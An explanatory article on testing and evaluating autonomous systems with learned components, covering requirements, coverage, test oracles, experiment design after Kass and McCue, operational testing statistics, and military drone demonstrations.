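# Testing and validating autonomous systems that learn, so that human supervisors can trust them

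## What is being tested, and why checking requirements one by one falls short

Test and evaluation means finding out what a machine does, and how well, before people depend on it. Its established methods were developed for machines that did what an operator or a written program told them to do. Engineers now also build aircraft, ground vehicles, boats and software that choose their own actions in situations nobody scripted. Testers of these autonomous systems have to examine the systems' judgement as well as their engines and radios. Most of the writing on the problem comes from armed forces and the institutes that advise them, but some of the better methods and data come from work on driverless cars, civil aviation, spacecraft and AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision).

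### A search aircraft and its parts

An uncrewed aircraft might be sent to search an area for vehicles. A supervisor on the ground gives it a boundary on a map, a time limit and a description of the vehicles to look for. The aircraft then chooses its own route, scans the ground with a camera and decides what to report.

A simpler, automated drone could cover the same area by flying parallel lines between stored points and photographing whatever lay below. The US Department of Defense's *Technology Investment Strategy 2015‐2018* (2015) distinguishes automated systems, which perform well-defined tasks with predetermined responses, from autonomous ones, which can respond to situations that their makers neither programmed nor anticipated. If low cloud covered the eastern half of the area, the automated drone would photograph the cloud. The autonomous search aircraft might descend below it, search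 the west first and come back, or skip the east and tell the supervisor.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) distinguishes autonomy from artificial intelligence (AI), though people often use the words interchangeably. Autonomy means that people have delegated a task to a machine, and AI is one way of carrying out the task. Delegation here means giving a system authority to make a kind of decision without a person approving each one.

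The aircraft's route planner can be rule-based. Programmers specify how much fuel a kilometre of flight uses, how close the aircraft may come to high ground, and how the planner should weigh fuel use against distance from high ground. The aircraft's vehicle detector is a learned component, which means its behaviour comes from training on data, in this case thousands of aerial pictures in which people have marked the vehicles. No programmer wrote a rule for what a lorry looks like from above. The Department of Defense describes a driverless ground vehicle with a similar mix of rule-based and learned components, and points out that a machine can be autonomous without any learned components.

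This difference matters in testing because an engineer can find the rule that made the planner send the aircraft west, but there is no rule to find when the detector calls a haystack a lorry. Haugh, Sparrow and Tate (2018), in *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems*, likened the output of such a component to an intuition or a hunch. Farrell, Luckcuck, Ferrando and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, call the developer's choice between the two approaches a compromise, because rule-based ones are often easier to check but learned ones typically scale better.

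Testers both verify and validate the finished aircraft. Verification checks that a system meets its specification, the list of requirements that the buyer and the builder agreed on. Validation checks that it does what its users need in the conditions where they will use it. If the specification requires the detector to find nine lorries in ten in a standard set of pictures, and it does, the detector has passed verification. But when a unit flies the aircraft over a valley full of farm machinery, it reports forty tractors an hour as possible lorries, and by the second day the supervisor has stopped reading the reports. The aircraft still meets its specification, but it fails validation for use in that valley.

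A system's trustworthiness is how well, how safely and how predictably it performs. Trust is a person's willingness to rely on the system, and two supervisors who have watched the same flights may trust it to different degrees. The Department of Defense lists effective performance first among the components of trustworthiness, followed by safety, security and reliability. It also includes people's ability to understand the system and take control when something goes wrong, and the system's ability to report problems it cannot handle. The search aircraft therefore monitors its fuel, its navigation and its detector's confidence, and warns the supervisor when one of them looks bad. Testers need to check these warnings as much as the flying.

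A commander wants the supervisor to have calibrated trust, which rises and falls with the system's actual performance in the situation at hand. If the detector is good over desert and poor over towns, a supervisor with calibrated trust accepts its reports from the desert and checks those from the towns. Strausberger (2017), in *T&E of Autonomous Systems*, urged testers to look for too much trust as well as too little, but left open whether this job belongs to developmental testers, who look for faults while engineers are still building the system; operational testers, who judge a near-final system with ordinary users under realistic conditions; or the people who train the users.

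How much the supervisor's trust matters depends on the supervisor's role. With a human in the loop, the aircraft proposes actions and a person approves or rejects each one. With a human on the loop, the aircraft acts while a person watches and steps in when necessary. With the human out of the loop, it acts without oversight. One flight can pass through all three: the aircraft asks before it descends near a village, cruises under supervision, then loses its radio link behind a ridge and continues alone. Testers have to try each arrangement, the handovers between them, and the case in which a person should intervene but does not. A person's presence does not by itself guarantee effective oversight. The Department of Defense gives the example of missile defence, where operators may have too little time to exercise any judgement, and may trust the system blindly or refuse to trust it.

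### What the operator used to absorb

If low cloud covers half a search area, the pilot of a crewed aircraft deals with it. The specification can leave this case out because anyone with a pilot's licence knows several ways to respond. Testers could therefore check the aircraft while examiners licensed the pilot. The National Research Council's *Autonomy Research for Civil Aviation* (2014) explains that this division worked because the human operators had almost all the intelligence, which made the standards for aircraft and crew largely independent. The Department of Defense quoted this explanation in its 2015 strategy. The Council concluded that once human and machine share the intelligence, assessing the whole system requires a different approach, even if somebody finds a good way to check the software.

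According to the Department of Defense in 2015, those who certified a system often assumed that its operator would make up for the software's brittleness, meaning its inability to cope with errors or new situations. The operator was the last person monitoring the system, and could shut it off or recover from a failure. Haugh and colleagues add that testers also relied on operators' training and common sense for safety on the test range, where the software is unfinished and may still contain serious bugs. They also note that designers used to guess roughly how people would use a machine, and left tactics and training until long after they had settled the basic design. When the machine operates itself, its tactics are part of its design, so testers have to check them much earlier.

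A pilot's licence also rests on an inference from tested skills to untested ones. An examiner who watches a candidate handle a crosswind and a failed engine concludes that the candidate will probably cope with a flock of birds too. This is usually sound because certain human abilities are known to occur together. The same inference is unsafe for a detector. One that finds lorries in desert and forest may miss them in snow, or miss lorries with blue roofs, and its results in desert and forest give little warning of this.

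So one test now has to cover what two used to, showing both that the airframe, camera and radio work and that the software makes good choices with them. Where a supervisor remains, testers must test the supervisor and the aircraft together, since an aircraft that hands back control at a bad moment can fail even when its software is sound and the human is competent.

### From the 2015 strategy to the 2025 guidebook

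American defence planners anticipated this problem before they had many such machines to test. In 2012 the Defense Science Board, an advisory panel, reported that the military had fielded autonomous systems without putting them through the formal test process, under the pressure of recent wars. Two years later the National Research Council identified the four most urgent and difficult research projects for autonomy in civil aviation. One was to characterise and bound the behaviour of systems that adapt or that respond differently to the same input.

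The 2015 strategy was a research plan from a working group whose members came from the armed services' laboratories and test centres. The Department of Defense wrote that testing all possible states and all ranges of inputs was becoming unachievable, and that existing methods were insufficient by themselves. It asked for requirements precise enough for software to analyse, designs that produce evidence as engineers build them, and ways to reuse results from early research through to the final operational test. It also wanted monitors that could catch bad decisions during operation, and explicit written arguments for why all this evidence showed the system was acceptably safe. The plan would move most of the effort to the years before a complete system reached a test range.

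By September 2025 the Department of Defense had written a guidebook on the subject, mainly for independent government test teams. It covers only military systems that act physically in the world, whether their decisions come from learned components or from complex written rules. This includes the search aircraft, but not a program that only advises a commander or an automatic device without complex rules. The guidebook, which is not a directive, sets out two overarching challenges and thirteen specific ones, and matches them with methods. In a disclaimer, the department makes no claim that the methods are sufficient to guarantee success.

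Ten years of work produced a much better catalogue but no finished procedure. Farrell and colleagues, reporting on a workshop of specialists in software verification and robotics, still describe the assurance of autonomous systems as unresolved. Meanwhile, the pressure to field these systems has grown. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) contrasts the Pentagon's call for a rapid AI transformation with eight bottlenecks, using autonomous drones as the case study.

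### Too many situations, and no answer key

The operating conditions of a system are the stated range of environments, tasks and threats within which it should work. Coverage is how much of that range the tests have sampled. A short list for the search aircraft has twelve factors: time of day, cloud, wind, haze, terrain, ground cover, type of vehicle, how well its crew has hidden it, civilian traffic, quality of satellite navigation, quality of the radio link, and air defences. Allow each factor only four levels, so that the wind, say, is calm, light, strong or gusting. The number of different combinations is four multiplied by itself twelve times over:

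4¹² = 16,777,216

At ten trials a day, every day of the year, one flight for each combination would take about 4,600 years.

Twelve factors is a short list. The Department of Defense names ten for weather alone, and estimates that an autonomous system could face billions to trillions of conditions and scenarios. With four levels each, sixteen factors give 4.3 billion combinations and twenty give 1.1 trillion. These counts also treat a flight as one unchanging situation. The Department of Defense pointed out in 2015 that an autonomous system's decisions may depend on what it met earlier, and that other people react to what it does. For example, a driver who hears the aircraft pulls in under the trees. If each choice depends on the present combination and the two before it, twelve factors give 16,777,216 cubed possible sequences, a number with twenty-two digits.

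A simulator that ran a thousand flights at once, and finished each in a minute, would get through the sixteen million combinations in under twelve days. How far to trust the simulator, and how to choose a smaller set of combinations that would teach the testers nearly as much, are separate questions. Even if the flights cost nothing and were perfectly realistic, someone would still have to judge whether the system behaved correctly in each of them.

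A test oracle is any means of judging whether a given behaviour was right. Some behaviours have a good one. An altimeter shows whether the aircraft held its height, and the testers know where the lorries are because they parked them. The decision to search the west first has no such oracle. Whether it was right depends on how fast the cloud was moving, how much fuel the detour used and how badly the supervisor wanted the eastern half, and experienced pilots might disagree. According to *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025), the lack of dependable oracles is the main obstacle in testing autonomous systems, because experts sometimes disagree about the correct manoeuvre in a novel situation and a fixed set of rules cannot generally capture every nuance of safe behaviour.

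Over a handful of flights, finding the lorries doesn't show that the aircraft chose a good route, because a poor route can succeed if a convoy happens to lie under it. Haugh and colleagues made the general point that good overall performance in limited test scenarios will not usually be enough to validate a system's decision-making. Testers can mark some choices as plainly wrong, such as flying into a hillside or circling one barn until the fuel runs low. Many other choices are defensible, and some are better than others, but there is no agreed way to grade them.

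### Behaviour that jumps, varies and changes

Conventional systems are not tested exhaustively either. The Department of Defense acknowledged this in 2015, when it called the belief that current software is exhaustively tested a misguided assumption. Aircraft have flown safely for decades after being tested in only a tiny sample of their possible conditions. So the sixteen million combinations cannot be the only difficulty.

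Physics lets engineers predict how an ordinary aircraft will behave between test points. An engineer who has measured a wing's lift at 100 knots and at 120 knots can confidently predict it at 110. Engineers can't have the same confidence with a learned component because, as the Department of Defense notes, there may be no underlying physical model that consistently predicts its outputs. A vehicle detector, for example, gives each picture a score and reports a vehicle when the score passes a threshold. Training places the boundary between "vehicle" and "no vehicle" wherever it best fits the training pictures, so two pictures that look the same to a person can fall on opposite sides of it. The detector may find a lorry with the sun at 30 degrees and at 34 degrees but miss it at 32.

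The guidebook gives the example of a driverless vehicle that might brake whenever its camera detects a certain shade of red, because that shade was enough to identify the stop signs in its training data. The vehicle would pass every test that used ordinary stop signs, but it would also stop for a red awning. Similarly, the search aircraft's detector could have learned to rely on the sharp shadows that vehicles cast in sunlight, and could miss half the lorries under an overcast sky. An enemy can also look for these weaknesses. The Department of Defense warns that small, carefully chosen changes to the input can deceive a learned component, and often no operator is present to notice that the result is odd.

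Even the same test can give different results on different days. An aircraft sent twice over the same ground, in the same weather, with the same lorries in the same places, may fly two different routes. The National Research Council calls such systems nondeterministic because they do not always respond in the same way, even to identical inputs. A trained network whose internal settings are fixed will usually return the same output for exactly the same picture, but gusts and electrical noise in the camera mean that the aircraft never gets exactly the same picture twice. A few altered pixels can push one score over the threshold, which makes the planner turn the aircraft for a closer look and changes the rest of the flight.

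One successful flight therefore shows that the aircraft can find the lorries in those conditions, but measuring how often it will find them takes repeated flights. Ten flights for each combination would take 46,000 years instead of 4,600. The variation also makes the missing answer key a bigger problem, because both routes may have been good. People who test AI agents face the same problem. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes how one query can bring different and equally acceptable responses, so a check has to be loose enough to accept them and tight enough to catch real failures. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) likewise treats correctness as a distribution of behaviours instead of a pass or a fail.

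All of this assumes that the aircraft does not change after testing. Some systems, however, go on learning after release. The Department of Defense says this is not yet widespread, but that it would make each test result a snapshot of the system at one moment. Its example is a ground vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches, learns to avoid brown surfaces, and then avoids harmless brown ground as well. Observers might barely notice the change. A search aircraft that spent a month over farmland might similarly learn to ignore tractors and any military vehicles that look like them. Long service in common situations can also erase training that a system seldom uses, including training for rare but important situations. Haugh and colleagues observe that testers have traditionally assessed a system as it is, but would now have to predict what it might become.

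Freezing the learned parts before release removes that worry. Developers can still retrain the detector and load a new version, however, and according to *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing*, a single update to a model, a control policy or the training data can affect hundreds of interconnected components. Drift is the usual term for a change in a system's behaviour or surroundings that makes earlier test results a poor guide. Systems that keep learning need their own test methods, and a test report on any of these machines, whether or not it keeps learning, should give the software version.

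### What a pass on every requirement leaves out

The traditional way to test a complex system is to break its task into requirements and check each one. This works well for a fuel pump, but with autonomous behaviour, problems start when engineers write the requirements. The Department of Defense gives the example of a robot arm that has to pick up a tool without hitting anything. Engineers who specify this in detail may require the arm both to avoid contact with objects and to grasp the tool, which is an object. If they list the objects to avoid, something not on the list will turn up in the workspace. Engineers also commonly remove the behaviour from the requirements as untestable, which leaves the designer with a requirement too general to build from.

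The search aircraft's specification would contain similar pairs. For example, the aircraft shall search the whole area, and it shall return with a reserve of fuel. It can pass tests of both requirements on a calm day, but it cannot meet both in a strong headwind. The buyer needs to know which one it will give up, and when, and checking each requirement alone does not show this.

Checking a requirement also shows only that it holds under the conditions tested. Farrell and colleagues describe a robotic arm meant to grasp debris in orbit. Engineers had written twenty requirements for it, including choosing a good point to grip, avoiding collisions and applying the right force. Some requirements that appeared satisfactory in simulation ran into hardware limitations when the engineers moved to a physical testbed.

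Checking requirements one by one also misses combinations of difficulties. Suppose the aircraft's specification has one requirement for each of the twelve factors: it shall find vehicles at night, in haze, in strong wind, and so on. The natural way to check them is to keep eleven factors at their easiest level and step the twelfth through its other three levels. One flight with everything easy, plus three for each factor, makes 37 flights, or less than four days' work. If the aircraft succeeds on all of them, it passes every requirement. Yet the testers have sampled only one combination in about 450,000, and no flight included more than one difficulty. Each of the 66 pairs of factors has sixteen joint settings, and the testers have flown none of the nine in which both factors are away from their easiest level.

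Whether that matters depends on how the factors act together. Haze alone might lower the detection rate from nearly 100 per cent to 95, and a low sun alone might do the same. If the two effects were independent, the rate with both would be about 90 per cent, and the testers would have learned most of what they needed from the 37 flights. But a low sun behind haze can wash out the contrast on which the detector depends, so the true rate might be 40 per cent. The results for each factor alone would not show which of these rates was right. In 2015 the Department of Defense had already warned that interactions between seemingly insignificant factors can cause unintended behaviour, and had asked what kind of test would be good enough to reveal it.

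The parts of the aircraft interact, as weather conditions do. The detector passes its tests on stored pictures, most of them taken from straight overhead, and the planner passes when engineers feed it perfect detections. On the assembled aircraft, the planner banks the aircraft steeply for another look at a vehicle, the camera swings to an angle that is rare in the training pictures, and the detector loses the vehicle. The planner, now without a target, levels the aircraft and flies on.

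## Experiments that test a hypothesis and tests under operational conditions

Suppose the engineers blame the steep turns for the lost vehicles. They write a new search policy, the part of the planner that chooses where to fly next, which makes the aircraft circle a possible lorry in wide, shallow turns. They need an experiment to learn whether the change makes the aircraft find more lorries. The army that might buy the aircraft needs an operational test to learn whether an ordinary unit, using the finished product against people who are trying to hide, will find enough of them. Neither kind of trial is a good substitute for the other.

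### What an experiment consists of

*A Framework for Understanding Experiments* (2008) describes an experiment as a way to find out whether A causes B. Its author, Richard Kass, had spent 18 years as a test officer, analyst and test director with the US Army's test command. The hypothesis takes the form "if a unit uses the new capability, then its effectiveness will increase". For the search aircraft, it might be "if the aircraft flies the new policy, then it will find a larger share of the lorries".

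Kass breaks every experiment into five elements. The treatment is the possible cause, here the new policy. The experimental unit is whoever carries out the treatment, here the aircraft and its supervisor. The effect is the result that the experimenters measure, such as whether the aircraft reports a hidden lorry within an hour. A trial is one observation of the unit with or without the treatment, including all the surrounding conditions, such as haze or how well the supervisor slept. The analysis compares one trial with another. If the engineers ran a hundred flights with the new policy and none with the old, they would have the first four elements but nothing to compare.

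A year later, Kass (2009) presented the same ideas to a working group of the Pentagon's operational testers. His briefing, *Framework For Understanding Experiment Design Validity*, showed how a hypothesis has to become more specific before anyone can test it. In one example, a commander hopes that better surveillance will leave the enemy nowhere to hide. The experimenters turn this into a claim that a particular system will track a target continuously, and then into a numerical prediction that the data can contradict.

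### A two-day experiment and its flaw

In Kass's main example, a unit tries to detect targets that appear only briefly. It uses its current sensors on the first day of an exercise and new ones on the second, and the experimenters compare the percentage of targets detected. The experiment has to meet four requirements before they can conclude that the new sensors caused an increase.

The unit must be able to use the new capability. Kass calls it almost a truism that most military experiments mainly show that the new equipment was not ready. The hardware fails, the operators have had too little training, or nobody has yet worked out the best way to use the equipment. The scenario may also give the equipment no chance to make a difference, according to the 2009 briefing. For example, over an empty plain with one lorry in the open, the search aircraft would fly much the same route under either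 policy.

The experimenters must also be able to detect a change. If the number of detections stays the same on the second day, the new sensors may be no better, or random variation may have hidden an improvement. Experimenters reduce variation by calibrating their instruments, presenting only one or two kinds of target, and keeping the time of day and visibility constant. They can also collect more observations.

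If detections rise, the experimenters have to isolate the reason, which the two-day design cannot do. The operators spent the first day practising on the targets, so they might have found more on the second day with either set of sensors. In 2009, Kass illustrated this learning effect with a numerical example in which two equally good systems each earn one point a day. The crew's practice adds nothing on Monday, one point on Tuesday, two on Wednesday and three on Thursday, so the daily scores are 1, 2, 3 and 4, whichever system the crew uses.

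| Order over four days | Current system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Current, current, new, new | 3 | 7 |
| Current, new, current, new | 4 | 6 |
| Current, new, new, current | 5 | 5 |

Only the last order correctly shows that the systems are equal, and it works only because the crew improves by the same amount each day. If the crew learned quickly and then levelled off, with daily scores of 1, 3, 4 and 4, the same order would give the current system 5 and the new one 7. Kass therefore also recommends training the crew to its best performance before the first trial.

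Using two crews, one for each system, removes the order effect but introduces differences between the crews. One crew may be more skilled, or have a single outstanding member who raises its score. The crew with the old equipment may resent having it, or try harder to compensate.

In trials of the search aircraft, the supervisor, the drivers who hide the lorries and the engineers all learn from flight to flight, and the engineers may be tempted to fix a bug overnight. The engineers can freeze both versions of the software, toss a coin before each flight to decide which policy to load, and not tell the supervisor or the drivers which one was chosen. This is easier with software than with Kass's sensors, because nobody has to bolt anything on or off the aircraft.

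The last requirement is that the results apply to real operations. That depends on whether the equipment, people, scenario and enemy in the experiment resemble the real ones closely enough.

### Control against realism

Kass argues that no experiment can fully meet all four requirements, because measures that help with one tend to work against another. If the engineers use one type of lorry, one patch of desert and only clear mornings, they remove most of the noise and can be fairly confident about what caused a change, but they don't know whether the same change would appear in a wooded valley in the rain. If they fly in all weathers and let the drivers hide anywhere, the results are more relevant to real use, but the detection rate varies so much that a real improvement may not show. Repeating the trial makes the estimate more precise, but as Kass pointed out in 2009, it also makes the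 players familiar with the scenario, which makes the scenario less realistic.

He advises experimenters to favour control when they expect a small effect and need to measure it precisely, and realism when they expect a large effect and mainly want to know whether it will appear with typical units in the field.

The choice of venue involves the same trade-off. Kass compares four.

| Venue | What happens | Strengths | Weaknesses |
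|---|---|---|---|
| Analytic war game | Officers plan a campaign against an opposing team, and umpires decide the outcome of each move | Can reveal the effect of major differences in strategy | Two campaigns differ in so many ways that nobody can isolate the cause |
| Constructive simulation | A computer fights a whole battle without human intervention, then repeats it with one thing changed | Best at detecting a change and isolating its cause | Relies on many assumptions, so critics doubt that the results apply to real operations |
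| Human-in-the-loop simulation | Military staff make decisions in real time, using simulated sensors and forces | Reflects human decisions better than a closed simulation | People often play differently against a computer, and their choices add variation |
| Field experiment | Military units use working prototypes in the real environment | Closest to real operations | The prototype has to work, and there are seldom enough trials to isolate a cause |

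The engineers could compare their two policies over thousands of simulated searches, then have a supervisor oversee a simulated aircraft to see whether the wide turns are confusing, before flying a real one. Kass calls such a series a campaign and argues that it can build confidence even though no single experiment is sufficient. He would let some bad ideas through the early stages because later, more realistic experiments can still rule them out, while nobody returns to a good idea that was rejected after a crude simulation.

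One kind of campaign uses simulations before and after a large exercise. The experimenters first simulate many combinations of equipment and enemy. They take the best combination to the exercise and test it in the scenario that suits it best. Afterwards, they adjust the simulation to match what happened and run the alternatives again. Kass chooses a favourable scenario because new equipment rarely performs as well in the field as in simulation, and if it fails there it will most likely fail elsewhere too. A failure in such an exercise is therefore strong evidence against the equipment, while a success is much weaker evidence for it because the experimenters chose a scenario that favoured it.

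### What an operational test adds

In 1983 the US Congress created a Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in the Pentagon, separate from the officials who develop and buy weapons. Title 10 of the US Code, which governs the armed forces, defines an operational test as a field test under realistic combat conditions to determine whether equipment is effective and suitable for use in combat by typical military users. Major weapons programmes have long had to complete such a test before going beyond low-rate production. A computer simulation alone does not count, and the law largely bars the manufacturer's employees from helping to run the test.

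For the search aircraft, representative equipment means an aircraft like the ones the unit will receive, with the same software version, trained detector and onboard computer. A detector that performed well on a large laboratory machine may process fewer pictures per second in the air.

Typical users are soldiers with the normal amount of training. Kass warns against testing with a "golden crew", who get better results than typical users would. An engineer who has watched the aircraft for a year, for example, knows which of its reports to ignore. Kass warns equally against using participants with too little training.

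In an operational test, the opponent has to react to the system. For example, drivers who have learned the sound of the aircraft switch off their engines or park among farm machinery. The Department of Defense recommends testing threats both separately and together, so the drivers might use camouflage while another team jams the radio link. It admits that some hostile conditions are hard to simulate fully.

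People often complain that such a test is unfair, but McCue (2005), in *Wotan's Workshop*, a study of military experiments before the Second World War, observed that they tend to confuse a fair test with a fair fight. Nobody should want a fair fight, since a real enemy will not offer one, but people who reject it often give up the fair test as well. The drivers may use every hiding place in the valley, but if they listen to the range-safety radio to learn when the aircraft takes off, the testers learn nothing about how well it finds drivers who don't know it is coming. McCue notes that participants in ordinary exercises expect some cheating, and even defend it as creative thinking, but that it is unacceptable in experiments.

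The verdict covers effectiveness, which is whether typical users can accomplish the mission with the equipment, and suitability, which is whether they can keep using it. Suitability depends on reliability, maintenance, training and similar matters. An aircraft that finds most of the lorries but needs nine hours of repairs after every flight might be effective but unsuitable. For autonomous systems, the Department of Defense wants the final evaluation to include other crewed and uncrewed equipment. It also wants tactics settled early in development, though it acknowledges that this is hard when the technology is changing quickly.

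A detector's results in one place are a poor guide to its results in another, so an operational test in the desert does not show how well the aircraft will perform in snow. Wojton, Porter and colleagues (2019) compare machines with people in *Operational Testing of Systems with Autonomy*, a briefing from the Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the Pentagon. They say testers can assume that an 18-year-old will manage to walk on sand, snow and asphalt, but need evidence for a machine.

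### 304 flights and 40 flights

Let each trial be one flight over an area in which the testers have hidden one lorry. The old policy finds the lorry on 60% of flights, and the engineers hope that the new one will find it on 75%. The number of flights they need depends on the risks they will accept. A common choice is a 5% chance of declaring a difference, in either direction, when the policies are equally good, and an 80% chance of noticing the improvement if it is as large as they hope. The number of flights with each policy is then

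n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.675 × 0.325) + 0.84 × √(0.60 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.25)]² ÷ (0.75 − 0.60)² ≈ 152

The average of the two detection rates is 0.675, and the average miss rate is 0.325. The square roots measure how much the results vary by chance. The multipliers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. At ten flights a day, the 304 flights would take about a month.

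Small improvements take many flights to detect because the formula divides by the square of the difference. If the engineers hoped for 67.5% instead of 75%, they would need about 644 flights with each policy. Kass suggests accepting a 10% risk of a false alarm where 5% is too stringent, which would reduce the 152 flights to about 120.

Suppose the old policy finds the lorry on 91 of its 152 flights and the new one on 114. The improvement is 15 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 5 to 26. If a coin toss decided which policy flew each time, the engineers have good reason to believe that the new policy caused the improvement, and they can justify keeping it. But they can't promise the army a detection rate of 75%, because the drivers parked where the engineers told them to, the weather was good, and the supervisor had been flying the aircraft for a month.

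Suppose an ordinary unit makes 40 searches in an operational test and finds the lorry in 28. The observed detection rate is 70%, with a 95% interval from roughly 55% to 82%. If the army needs at least half of the lorries found, this result supports buying the aircraft for use in similar places against similar enemies. If it needs 60%, the evidence isn't strong enough, because a true rate of 57% could plausibly have produced 28 finds.

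The interval also assumes that the 40 searches were independent. If the unit made them in a few long missions, and haze one afternoon spoiled five in a row, they provide less information than 40 independent searches would. If they provided only as much as 20 independent searches, the interval would widen to about 48% to 85%.

The 40 searches do not support the claim that the new policy is better. Nobody flew the old policy under the same conditions, and the interval includes both 60% and 75%. The ten-point difference between the old policy's 60% in the engineers' experiment and the unit's 70% does not measure the effect of the new policy, because the terrain, the crew and the opposition also changed. The old policy might have scored 45% against drivers who were trying to hide, or 72% in a valley with fewer trees.

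### Discovery and demonstration

The Department of Defense uses the word "experimentation" more loosely than Kass. In its 2025 guidebook, experimentation is a process of discovery, meant to explore unknowns rather than confirm specifications. Testers expose the system to many scenarios, including rare and extreme ones, to see what unexpected behaviour emerges. Requirements may be fluid or absent, so an objective in the test plan can begin "Explore the...", and the criteria for judging the results may change during the experiment.

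Much of this is not experimentation by McCue's definition. He writes that an experiment has an event with more than one possible outcome, a question with more than one possible answer, and a matching of outcomes to answers that the experimenter normally fixes beforehand. His example is litmus paper, which turns blue in a base and red in an acid. An event is a demonstration if only one outcome is possible or if nobody could tell the outcomes apart, and an exploration if people decide what the outcome means only after seeing it.

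McCue's account is in one way more permissive than Kass's. McCue does not require a hypothesis, a control group or a statistically adequate number of trials, and he counts simple measurement as an experiment. The operational test of the search aircraft would qualify under his account if the army decided in advance how many finds would be enough.

Exploratory flights show why engineers need to decide beforehand what a result would mean. Suppose they fly the aircraft over lakes, scrapyards and snow, and it spends twenty minutes circling a lake. They look through the recordings and notice that the sun was low and the water was glittering. This is a useful discovery, and no list of requirements would have led them to it. But they searched the recordings for anything unusual, and with enough recordings they were bound to find something. To learn whether glitter causes the circling, they need to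 fly over the same lake again with the sun high and low, and decide beforehand how much more circling would count as evidence.

An event can look realistic and still be a poor experiment. McCue mentions the American general Billy Mitchell's bombing trials, which used a real ship and real aeroplanes but may still have led people to a wrong conclusion because of one or two artificial features. A US Navy school for fighter controllers used tricycles in place of aeroplanes and still produced new knowledge about directing fighters. McCue argues that experimenters need a theory of how the result comes about to judge which artificial features matter. The engineers' theory is that steep turns spoil the camera's view. If it is right, they may be able to use a cardboard lorry in their experiment, but not a camera mounted at a different angle.

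### Where the two overlap

Kass supposed that about half of test engineers and analysts might call testing and experimenting similar, and that far fewer experimenters would. The Pentagon associates tests with buying equipment and experiments with exploring new concepts, but the techniques are harder to separate. The working group that heard his 2009 briefing existed to apply designed experiments to operational testing. In his slides, Kass repeatedly suggested, in the form of questions, that the framework for experiments also fits operational tests. He asked, for instance, whether any operational test has the same five components as an experiment.

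An operational test can easily contain an experiment. The army could randomly assign 20 of its 40 searches to daylight and 20 to darkness, and might get 17 finds by day and 11 by night. This result, obtained with ordinary users and a reactive enemy, would be weak evidence that darkness lowers the detection rate, because the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 2 to 53 percentage points. Testers can learn more from the same number of flights by varying several factors at once in a planned pattern, known as a factorial design.

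The Department of Defense also sees a need to shift from separate developmental and operational tests to continuous evaluation, because it expects future autonomous systems to need testing after units have received them.

The two kinds of trial still differ in how to treat a failure. If soldiers with normal training can't work out how to use the aircraft, an experiment on the search policy is ruined because it can't measure the policy's effect. For an operational tester, the same failure is an important result. An experimenter can therefore bring in a specialist to help the soldiers, but an operational tester should do so only if the unit would have the specialist in wartime.

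### Four fighter drones in Florida

On 3 December 2026 the US Air Force confirmed that some of its new Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed fighters designed to fly with crewed ones, had left Nevada for an exercise called Emerald Flag. Trevithick and Altman (2026) reported in *USAF 'Fighter Drones' Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* that flight trackers followed two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s to Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida. A test wing at a nearby base has led the exercise since 2020, usually focusing on networks and command systems.

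Emerald Flag, which an Air Force spokesperson called a "test event", had several purposes. Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, director of operations at the unit that prepares the drones for service, said in September that it would be the first live trial of the whole chain of steps in a mission with older and newer crewed fighters. He hoped to learn whether the radio and the button for designating a target worked. He also expected small steps like this one to build trust in the drones.

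The radio check is an experiment in McCue's sense, since the radio can work or fail and everyone knows beforehand what each result means. Completing the whole chain once would be a demonstration that the drones can do it. What the pilots learn about working with the drones, including how far they come to trust them, is exploration, because the Air Force has announced no measure of trust and no result that would count against the drones. It also has not announced a comparison, such as flying the same mission with and without the drones, so the exercise as a whole does not test a hypothesis in Kass's sense.

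Going by the published plan, the exercise is not an operational test either. The aircraft are prototypes (hence the Y in their names), a specialist unit is preparing them for service, and nobody has announced a finding on effectiveness or suitability. The Air Force had already ordered production batches of both types before the exercise.

The journey to Florida was a more conclusive demonstration. The drones cannot refuel in the air, and the distance is about 1,785 miles. If they made no stops, one flight is enough to prove that they can fly that far. To learn how often they would complete the journey, the Air Force would have to observe many flights.

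### One strike in the snow

In January 2026 a small drone flew over a snow-covered test range in Sweden, chose a target and bombed it. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, pointed out that the drone relied on a map drawn by people. A Ukrainian account, InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі штучним інтелектом сам обрав ціль* (2026), gives more detail. The drone came from the arms company BAE Systems and carried software from the Swedish firm Scaleout. It detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to the vehicle and dropped an explosive. People had defined the mission and its limits and pressed the button to start. A pilot stood by with an unbroken radio link but did not intervene.

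InternetUA fittingly describes the event as a technology demonstration, although the drone could have missed, so it was not quite McCue's event with a single guaranteed outcome. The published accounts do not include a question the flight was meant to answer, the number of attempts or a comparison. They show that this combination of drone and software could find, rank and hit a vehicle at least once. With one success in one attempt, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from 2.5% to 100%.

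The conditions were also narrow. Scaleout's account of its tests at Karlskoga in Sweden describes snow, a temperature of −18 °C and a fixed list of target types, though it names a different airframe and may concern other flights. Supporters of such drones expect them to resist jamming because the software needs no radio link to choose a target. The radio link worked throughout the January trial, so the strike does not show what the drone would do without one.

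It is also unclear why the drone chose that vehicle. It may have followed the priorities that people gave it, or it may have flown to the largest dark shape on the snow, and a single strike would look the same either way. To distinguish these explanations, testers could leave the vehicles where they were, reverse the order of priority before a randomly chosen half of the flights, and decide beforehand which vehicle the drone should choose under each order. If the drone kept flying to the engineering vehicle when that vehicle was at the bottom of the list, the ranking would not be guiding its choice.

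## Choosing which situations to test

A test team that makes about 300 flights in a month will test only a tiny fraction of the search aircraft's sixteen million combinations of conditions, so what it learns depends heavily on which combinations it picks.

### Varying several factors at once

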